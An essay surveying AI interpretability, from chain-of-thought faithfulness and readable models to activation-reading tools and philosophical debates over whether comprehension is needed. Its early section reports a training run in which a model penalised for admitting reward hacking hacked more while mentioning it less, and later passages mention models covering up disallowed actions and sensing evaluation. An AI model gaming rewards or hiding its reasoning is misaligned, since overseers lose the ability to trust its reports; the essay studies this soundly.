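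Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps often help the model reach the answer, so they are more closely connected to it than a justification written afterwards. But the model produces them in the same way as any other text, and they do not show how its weights produce each word. Sun treats chains of thought as one of several forms of explanation and holds that researchers have to test their faithfulness.

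One type of test changes part of the input and checks whether the model's stated reasons account for any change in its output. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and writes that the applicant's income is too low. A tester changes only the applicant's district, and the model approves the loan. The district affected the decision, but the model's plausible explanation omitted it.

In October 2026, Google published a measurement of unfaithful reasoning in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents the company's safety work on its new model. The measurement concerns reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a shortcut to a good grade without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In one small training run, which was not part of any production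 model, a penalty for such shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and training rewards both equally.

The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
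| Words related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the second row roughly tracks the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. Google could tell that this was wrong because it also examined the solutions.

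In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The faithfulness of written reasoning can therefore change during training, so the result of an early test may not hold for the finished model. One small run cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

The same figures are also evidence that written reasoning is worth reading. Nearly nine in ten of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its reasoning at the start of the run, and almost two in three still were at the end. A reviewer who finds an admission in the reasoning has a strong lead, but still has to check the work when there is none.

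## Making models more comprehensible

If nobody can follow a lender's network, the lender can make its decisions more comprehensible in themselves either by replacing the network with a model that people can read or by having researchers learn more about how the network works. Rudin is the best-known advocate of replacement, at least for high-stakes decisions. In the second approach, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a trained network's internal computations to find out how they produce its outputs.

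### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin's first objection to explaining black boxes is that an explanation either makes the black box unnecessary or is sometimes wrong. Suppose the lender uses a simple model to explain its network's decisions. If the simple model matched the network perfectly, the lender could make its decisions with the simple model and discard the network. If it matched only 90 per cent of the time, it would be wrong about one applicant in ten, and applicants couldn't tell whether they were among them.

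A simple model may match a network's outputs by using different features, so the match alone does not show that it explains the network. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which approximated the secret COMPAS model with a linear one that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that does not. Rudin thinks it possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. She would rather call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations.

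The dilemma is sound for explanations that stand in for a whole model, but many explanations aren't meant to do that. The lender's statement that an income of 55 thousand would have been enough can be exactly true of a network without being able to replace it. Rudin separately objects that counterfactuals do not help people combine a model's output with information the model lacks. A judge might learn that one fewer prior offence would have changed a defendant's score, and still not know how far to adjust the score for an unusually brutal crime.

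Her remaining premise is that a readable model need not be less accurate. She makes the claim most strongly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a machine-learning program called CORELS found a list of rules that was about as accurate:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
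2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A clerk can apply this list in seconds and is unlikely to make a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries on a 130-entry form, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

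Rudin's other evidence includes a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize. In a project on New York's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and the most accurate predictors they ended up with were simple.

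These cases refute the common belief that accuracy always falls as readability rises. As an example of how uncritically people hold this belief, Rudin cites a chart from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows the trade-off with no units on its axes and no data behind it. The cases don't show that the trade-off never occurs, and Rudin accepts that some high-stakes applications could need a black box, though she had not come across one.

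Readable models also take more work to find. Programs like CORELS look for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to make the model one rule shorter. Suppose λ is 0.01, a list of three rules misclassifies 34 per cent of cases, and a list of ten misclassifies 31 per cent. The short list costs 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one 0.31 + 0.10 = 0.41, so the program prefers the short one. The difficulty is that there are far too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute. Larger problems can be much harder, and someone who knows the subject still has to decide what counts as readable.

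Rudin doubts that the market will supply readable models on its own, because companies can charge for a secret model but can hardly charge for four lines of rules. She suggests barring black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version of this proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

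### Many models with the same accuracy

It may seem lucky that such simple models exist for bail and credit. Rudin's explanation is that a given set of data usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.)

Suppose the lender tests its models on 1,000 past borrowers and the best one gets 850 right. With a different 1,000 borrowers, chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 11, so the lender has little reason to prefer this model to one that gets 845 right. There may be thousands of models that score about this well. Some will be much easier to read than others, as with the two versions of the loan formula with late fees, which made the same predictions although one appeared to reward missed payments.

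Rudin argues that the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can read. She suspects that large sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. She presents this as a theory about what is likely. If repayment depended on a thousand interacting quantities, every accurate model might be unreadable.

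A large Rashomon set also means that an applicant's result can depend on which model the lender picks. Two models that each classify 850 of 1,000 borrowers correctly can disagree about as many as 300 of them. A lender that picks the more readable model can truthfully tell each refused applicant how the model reached its decision, but an equally accurate model would have approved some of these applicants.

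### Readable features

A short rule is useless if its terms mean nothing to the reader. "If pixel 412 is brighter than pixel 97, the mole is malignant" is simpler than any rule in the Broward County list, but it doesn't help a doctor understand the diagnosis. Rudin accepts that counting rules or weights makes no sense for pixels, and that each field needs its own definition of interpretability.

For images, she and her colleagues built networks that work similarly to bird experts, who explain an identification by pointing at parts of the bird. During training, the network picks out parts of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. A viewer can see, side by side, the matched parts that the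 network used. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

However, the network also learns its own measure of similarity. The viewer can see that it matched two heads, but not whether it did so because of the colour, the shape or the blurred leaves behind them. Although the last step of the calculation is readable, the layers that feed it are about as opaque as before.

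### A language model trained on named concepts

Language is harder still, because a language model may need concepts for anything people write about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs attempted to supply these concepts in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), which presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights whose predictions pass through a layer of named concepts.

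The team first needed a list of concepts, so they had an existing language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 500 million tags. Software grouped similar tags, dropped incoherent groups and merged duplicates, leaving 33,732 labels, nearly all of them for subject matter. Another program then marked which labels applied to each passage in a collection of 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

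During training, Steerling had to learn to predict text and to detect these concepts at the same time. Its score for each possible token is a sum of contributions from named concepts, from further concepts that it forms for itself and that have no names, and from a remainder. Training penalises the model for detecting the wrong concepts, for leaving too much to the remainder, and for letting the named and unnamed concepts carry the same information. Invented figures for the word "goal" show what a reader would get:

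| Source | Contribution to the score of "goal" |
|---|---|
| Football (named) | 3.0 |
| Personal ambition (named) | 0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.0 |
| Remainder | 0.5 |
| Total | 5.0 |

Unlike LIME's weighted sum, this sum is part of the model's own calculation, so removing the football contribution at this layer lowers the score by exactly 3.0.

Steerling also learns by filling in words hidden by a special symbol, so it learns to treat that symbol as missing information. Most models have no neutral replacement of this kind, but with Steerling researchers can test how much a word mattered by replacing it with the symbol, which appeared often in training.

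To measure how much these constraints reduce performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They tested both ordinary language models, which predict the next token, and the fill-in type. They conclude that the concepts impose a small performance penalty that stays constant as scale increases. The concept layer accounts for about 89 per cent of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, but only 4 per cent in a model of Steerling's size. Steerling's average benchmark performance came within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

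The conclusion about how concepts affect performance is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it sounds. The models with concepts improved slightly faster as computing power increased, which Madsen and colleagues attribute partly to the heavy burden on the smallest ones. Steerling itself did a little worse than expected from the small models, with an error of 2.72 rather than the 2.61 given by the best-fitting curve. The open models used for comparison also differ from Steerling in ways other than lacking concepts, so the comparison cannot isolate the concepts' effect.

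Madsen and colleagues measured interpretability in four ways, all of which improved with computing power:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the model detect the right concepts in a passage? |
| Concept independence | Do named and unnamed concepts carry separate information? |
| Concept contribution | How much of each prediction comes from concepts, not the remainder? |
| Concept alignment | Do the words that a concept makes more likely fit its name? |

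None of these involves a person trying to understand the model. A language model judged the alignment, giving Steerling an average of 3.77 out of 5. Concept contribution was 87.6 per cent, but this includes the unnamed concepts. By the same measure, concepts would account for 90 per cent of the score for "goal", although the named ones account for only 70 per cent.

In a study of the concept list, nine annotators saw words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and noise in 17 per cent. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing their source. Names from the automated list averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts scored below 3. This is decent evidence that the labels make sense to people,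 but the annotators saw words from labelled text and did not have to predict what Steerling would write.

The evidence therefore shows a structure that could help people understand the model, but doesn't yet show that anyone understands it better. In a direct test, people would see the concepts behind one answer and predict the answer to an altered question, as Hong and Roth did with GPT-4's explanations. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the entire model, and they warn that a concept may encode more than its label suggests. A concept labelled "sports" might also encode information about gender, which a reader who saw only the label would miss.

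### Finding features and circuits

Most networks in use have no layer of named concepts, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the concepts after training. They start from activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons produce for a particular input. Because of superposition, one neuron may take part in many features, so researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

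In the network that stored three colours in two neurons, for example, green produces the values −0.5 and 0.87. A sparse autoencoder receives thousands of such pairs without colour labels. It converts each pair into a longer list of numbers, here three, and then rebuilds the pair from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises lists with many active entries. If most inputs contain a single colour, the best solution is to give each colour its own entry, because one active number is then enough to rebuild most pairs.

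Someone still has to work out what each entry means, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training never rewards entries for being readable. Researchers can test a label by checking how well it predicts when the entry is active, but a label may pass even if it describes something that only accompanies the real cause. Madsen and colleagues add that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different sets of features in the same model.

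A list of features does not explain how they work together. Philosophers who study mechanisms hold that an explanation has to identify a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised so that together they produce the behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, a group of connected features that does this is called a circuit. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two papers on tracing circuits on its Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025. The method has three main steps:

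1. Researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but consists of features they can inspect.
2. For one prompt, they draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the answer.
3. They change a feature in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The feature's role in producing the answer was still a hypothesis, since it might have had no effect. The researchers then suppressed it and put in a feature for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard for an explanation, because it could have refuted the hypothesis.

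They also describe its main weakness. The graph shows the workings of the replacement model, which researchers use as a stand-in for the original, assuming that the two work alike. But two systems can give the same outputs by different means. One calculator might multiply 7 by 8 while another looks up the answer in a stored table, and nobody could tell from their answers which was which. An intervention might reveal the difference, because changing one entry in the table would spoil only one answer. The Dallas test is stronger than a comparison of outputs because it intervened on the original model, which had to respond as predicted. But the swapped features came from the replacement model, so some doubt remains.

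A graph also covers only one prompt. It shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but researchers would need more tests to show that the model answers the same question about Miami in the same way. According to Šekrst and Geld, each graph took a great deal of human effort, which makes the method impractical for a model that people use billions of times a day.

### Whether the neurons were readable all along

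Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers may not need a second network. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model with about 32 billion weights, he estimates that, counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable.

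He thinks many neurons look incoherent because they start by responding to one idea and then expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, naming the parts of a network will be much easier than most researchers expected. Understanding the whole network could still be hard, as it was with the income model made of 500 readable decision trees.

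People also readily see themes where there are none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that appeared to respond. The standard analysis tested so many points in the fish that some passed by chance. If 10,000 independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 false alarms are expected. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random.

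Researchers can guard against this by running the same method on an untrained network and comparing the results. Cammarata's work has a different, partial safeguard. When he retrained an old image classifier with its original design, the late layers were still messy, but when he modernized the design, nearly every neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. His way of reading neurons evidently does not make everything look orderly.

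### Translating internal activity into text

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, and partial answers are now needed urgently. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss what led to an action. Investigators also want to know what caused particular incidents, such as models' attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

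Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already depends on them for some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these tools are attractive because the outputs of earlier ones, such as attribution graphs, "don't speak for themselves", whereas a sentence in English seems to.

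Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the translator works. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short description. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, by this measure:

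share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the share recovered is 0.7. Šekrst and Geld report shares of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models. Each translator reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The measure compares the original activation with the rebuilt one, so a false description can score well. If the first copy wrote "thinking about Paris" whenever the model was about to refuse a request, and the second copy learned to rebuild the refusal activation from those words, the score would be excellent. Šekrst and Geld distinguish between identifying an activation and explaining it, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. Anthropic's researchers reduce the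 risk by first training the translator on ordinary summaries and then penalising it for drifting from that style, which keeps the text readable but doesn't ensure that it is true.

Other researchers have found the problem in practice. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contain more unsupported details. Chen's alternative training method slows the growth of these details while keeping most of the usefulness. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, find that existing translators can omit or invent information. A single description can therefore mix true and false claims, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately.

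Mittelstadt and colleagues would call such a translation an explanation. It gives people information about a network without making the network any less complicated, and they have to check its faithfulness as with any other post-hoc method. If the checks succeed, it can still improve comprehension. For example, descriptions of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt pointed to that. Anthropic's researchers searched the training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses. They then understood a fault in the model and could confirm it without relying on the translator.

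Some claims are harder to confirm. In tests of the same model, the translator described the model as believing it was being evaluated. When the researchers made prompts more realistic and adjusted the relevant activations, the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that it could equally be a response to artificial wording or to a benchmark's format, since a response to either would have changed in the same way. Researchers would need artificial-looking prompts from real use and realistic-looking prompts from tests to tell these explanations apart.

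## Whether comprehension is needed

Readable models take work to find, and research on the internals of networks has so far produced partial answers with considerable effort. Several philosophers doubt that this effort is always worthwhile. Some argue that people can get what they want from a model in other ways, such as testing it. Others point out that patients rely on drugs and doctors without knowing how either works.

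### Krishnan's two claims

In "Against Interpretability" (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan first claims that "interpretability" and similar words lack a precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, sets out the reasoning. Roughly, people call a system interpretable if its users can understand it, but this doesn't say what it means to understand an algorithm, or whether users should understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. Someone who asks a friend to explain an answer doesn't want to hear which neurons fired, and a list of a network's activations is no better as a justification. Krishnan adds that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as a small number of weights, captures it.

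This is a fair complaint about the word "interpretability" used without qualification, but it is weaker when people specify who is interpreting which model and for what task, because the claim can then be tested. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Her second claim matters more in practice. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified belief in a model's outputs, fairness or safety. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they may overlook other ways to achieve those aims. How well those other ways work depends on the aim.

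### Justified belief and the record of a model

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer can't say why the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this view with two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert could not describe the mental process behind it. A network that has learned from millions of bird photographs and is nearly always right is much like the expert.

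Smart and colleagues think that most people who rely on machine learning already reason this way. Reliabilism doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. But a bank or hospital choosing a model needs some evidence that it is reliable, so in practice the argument depends on the model's record in tests.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that medicine has long relied on treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they knew its mechanism, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. London also describes treatments that had plausible explanations but did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was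 false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose 100 of the people a hospital screens have cancer. A readable model that finds 88 of them misses seven more than an opaque model that finds 95. Rudin would tell the hospital to look first for a readable model that also finds 95. If one exists, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque model.

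London wants regulators to limit each model to specific tasks, as they limit a drug to certain conditions. Each model would first be tested in trials against current care and would be checked continually afterwards, so trust in it would not rest on one good score. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, similarly observe that scientists still do not fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, so people trust it mainly because of the trials and institutions behind it.

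### Safety when conditions change

A model's good record is evidence of reliability only in the conditions where the model has been used. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light much more strongly than water, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck.

Suppose the lender's network is right for 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 60 per cent of self-employed ones. In a test where 95 per cent of applicants have salaries, it is right 88.5 per cent of the time. If the lender then advertises to freelancers and half its applicants are self-employed, the same network will be right only 75 per cent of the time. Breaking down the test results by type of employment would have revealed the weakness, but someone would have had to think of doing so.

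Grote (2023) argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the comparison with drugs fails here, because drug trial results carry over to new settings better than a model's test scores do. A hospital may label its data differently, treat a different mix of patients or use a different camera, and any of these can make a model malfunction. Grote cites a study in which Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text printed on the image, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. More tests on similar images would not have exposed this, because the same clues would have kept working.

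Grote accepts that transparency isn't strictly necessary for good performance in new settings, since developers could train a model on more varied data or remove misleading clues. But he doubts that either would be enough by itself in medicine, where datasets are usually small and there are too many possible clues to remove.

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a case in which even an accurate prediction could be dangerous. Their models estimated a pneumonia patient's risk of death, which a hospital might use to decide whom to admit. The models learned from the data that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. Without that care, they would have been at higher risk.

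A good predictive record doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to act on. Suppose 5 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they receive intensive care and 20 per cent if they don't, while 10 per cent of other patients die with ordinary care. A model trained on the records would correctly estimate the risk for asthma patients at 5 per cent, and a test on more records from the same hospitals would confirm it. If a hospital then used the model to send low-risk patients home, asthma patients could miss the intensive care they need and their death rate could rise to 20 per cent, making the prediction false.

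Researchers noticed the pattern because a readable set of rules, learned from the same data, included one linking asthma to lower risk. A neural network was more accurate, but Caruana and colleagues preferred a model that let them see the effect of asthma and correct it.

London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under current practice, which its data could show, but that this is different from predicting who most needs care. He thinks people should test a model on the exact decision they will use it for. He also warns that readable models can lead people to mistake associations for causes, for example by concluding that asthma protects against pneumonia.

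London is right about the model, but somebody still has to notice that the two questions differ. A trial of the admission decision might have revealed the error only after patients had died, but a doctor who read the rule could have objected before it began. Testing is indispensable for safety, and comprehension helps most with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

### Fairness

Checking for discrimination seems to require less comprehension because, as Burrell suggested, an auditor can compare how a model treats different groups without asking why. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical help. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The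 researchers needed to know what the algorithm predicted, but not how it calculated the prediction.

Such comparisons reveal only the differences that someone looks for. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating donated organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not guarantee trust in it, since anyone who learned of this penalty would trust the algorithm less. But the example also shows that comprehension can expose a flaw nobody thought to test for. If the same penalty were buried in a large network, an auditor comparing men with women, or one ethnic group with another, might never find it.

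A fair decision also needs acceptable grounds. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* illustrates the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's view with the Loomis case. On this view, anyone who explains Loomis's high-risk COMPAS rating by citing his criminal record must also show that such a record is a suitable basis for predicting reoffending.

Babic and colleagues therefore want to demand justification instead of explanation. They discuss a network that predicts when seriously ill patients will die. Explaining how it made a prediction would not settle whether doctors should tell the patient, which depends on the patient's dignity and autonomy. In organ allocation, the question is whether the resulting distribution of benefits and harms is ethically acceptable. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can readily understand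 it. This is plausible if those who judge the distribution know enough about it, but the red sports car example shows that they might not.

### Whether people are any more transparent

Supporters of opaque models often reply that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, cite evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who observed that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one. The checker is unlikely to give grooming as the reason.

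In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think demands like this set a double standard if they require an account of the system's inner workings, because no judge or loan officer could give such an account of their own. If Mary stays home on Saturday night, for example, her friends accept the explanation that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, without asking about the state of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues want automated decisions to be explained at this level. They support a legal right to explanation and disagree only about what form the explanation should take.

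Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. The concern is therefore a mistake.

Hill rejects the second premise, arguing that the concern is about the particular way in which AI is opaque. People are opaque in familiar ways. A manager knows that loan officers get tired, take shortcuts and favour people like themselves, and can watch for this. Nobody has comparable experience with a classifier that changes its answer because of an imperceptible alteration to an image.

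Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend holding algorithms to a higher standard in some situations. Scale is one reason. A loan officer who dislikes scruffy applicants might turn away a few dozen a year, who could then try another branch. If every branch uses the same flawed network, it could turn away thousands, and trying another branch would not help them.

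The evidence about human decisions is still a reason not to replace an accurate model with a person just to make decisions more transparent. It may also be a reason to ask more of people, for instance by requiring loan officers to record their reasons before they see how an applicant is dressed.

### Contesting decisions and answering for them

European law gives some people a right to an explanation so that they can challenge automated decisions. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation for this purpose often needs only to have roughly the form of the reasons people give each other and to track the system's behaviour. "Your income is too low for someone with a missed payment" has the right form, and the lender can test whether it tracks the model by changing only the income.

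Babic and colleagues argue that an algorithm's decision needs good reasons in its favour, but that these need not be the reasons that produced it. They compare the algorithm to a trial judge whose decision goes to an American appeals court. The appeals court looks for errors and checks whether the stated reasons are sound, but does not try to discover what really moved the judge.

This would allow some decisions that an applicant should be able to challenge. For example, a lender might refuse a loan because of the applicant's district but defend the refusal by citing income. Modest income may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it is not why this applicant was refused. Zerilli's tracking requirement would expose the problem, so an appeal should include that requirement.

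The applicant also needs someone to question. A model can't apologise, pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or organisation has to answer for what it does. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that public agencies should explain AI-supported decisions to the same standard as their other decisions. The agency then remains fully responsible, and people can ask about the decision in ordinary language. The rule is sensible as long as someone at the agency can find out the answers.

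A person in charge of an AI system may still be unable to correct its mistakes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* describes a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video can see that the person has no weapon and overrule the system without understanding it. A loan officer cannot check in advance whether an applicant will repay, so to overrule the lender's network responsibly, the officer needs to know what the network bases its prediction on or what it leaves out.

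### Scientific understanding

Scientists often use models to learn about the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that when a model fails to help them understand a phenomenon, the reason is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than difficulty comprehending the model. One of her examples is a network that recognises skin cancer in photographs. It can contribute to medical understanding despite its complexity, because extensive research connects the appearance of a mole to cancer. Another example is a network that was supposed to detect sexual orientation from faces. No comparable evidence connects faces to sexual orientation, and simplifying the network would not supply it.

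Black hole research fits this argument well. Radio telescopes gather such sparse data that many images are consistent with it, and analysis takes years. An image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 published in 2024 used data from 2018. Machine learning could speed this up, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers can rely on an opaque network if other methods independently check its results. The paper's greater concern is simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Physicists do not fully understand these simulations, so a network that depends on them would inherit their problems even if the network itself were easy to interpret.

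Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart object that Sullivan is right only if "understanding" has a weak sense. They argue that in the stronger sense of being able to explain why something happens, not understanding a network does limit what scientists can learn from it. Suppose the skin cancer network identifies dangerous moles better than any dermatologist. The evidence that appearance is connected to cancer is as good as before, but dermatologists can't explain the network's success or investigate the cause until someone discovers which aspect of a mole the network uses. Sullivan's point still holds for the next step, because dermatologists would need evidence from outside the network to show that this aspect is related to the disease.

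### Which purposes call for what

The same model may need to be comprehensible for one purpose and not for another:

| Purpose | What it calls for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for | Comprehension of the model | Tests cover only the cases that someone included. |
| Repairing a fault without creating another | Comprehension of at least the faulty part | A developer has to know what else the change will affect. |
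| Learning from a model why something happens | Comprehension, with evidence linking the model to the world | A correct prediction does not identify its cause. |
| Contesting a decision | An explanation | The person needs grounds that they can dispute and others can check. |
| Planning a new application | An explanation | The person needs to know which changes would be enough. |
| Deciding whether to overrule a model | An explanation, unless the operator has independent evidence | The operator has to know what the model missed. |
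| Comparing how a model treats known groups | Neither | Decisions and outcomes are enough. |
| Accepting an answer that is easy to check | Neither | Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,633. |
| Making routine predictions in stable conditions | Neither | A record that people keep checking is enough. |

A model can move from the bottom of this table to the top when its use changes. A health service that wants to forecast how many pneumonia patients will die next year under current practice can use Caruana's model without knowing how it handles asthma. But a hospital that wants to use the same model to decide whom to send home should have a doctor read it first.
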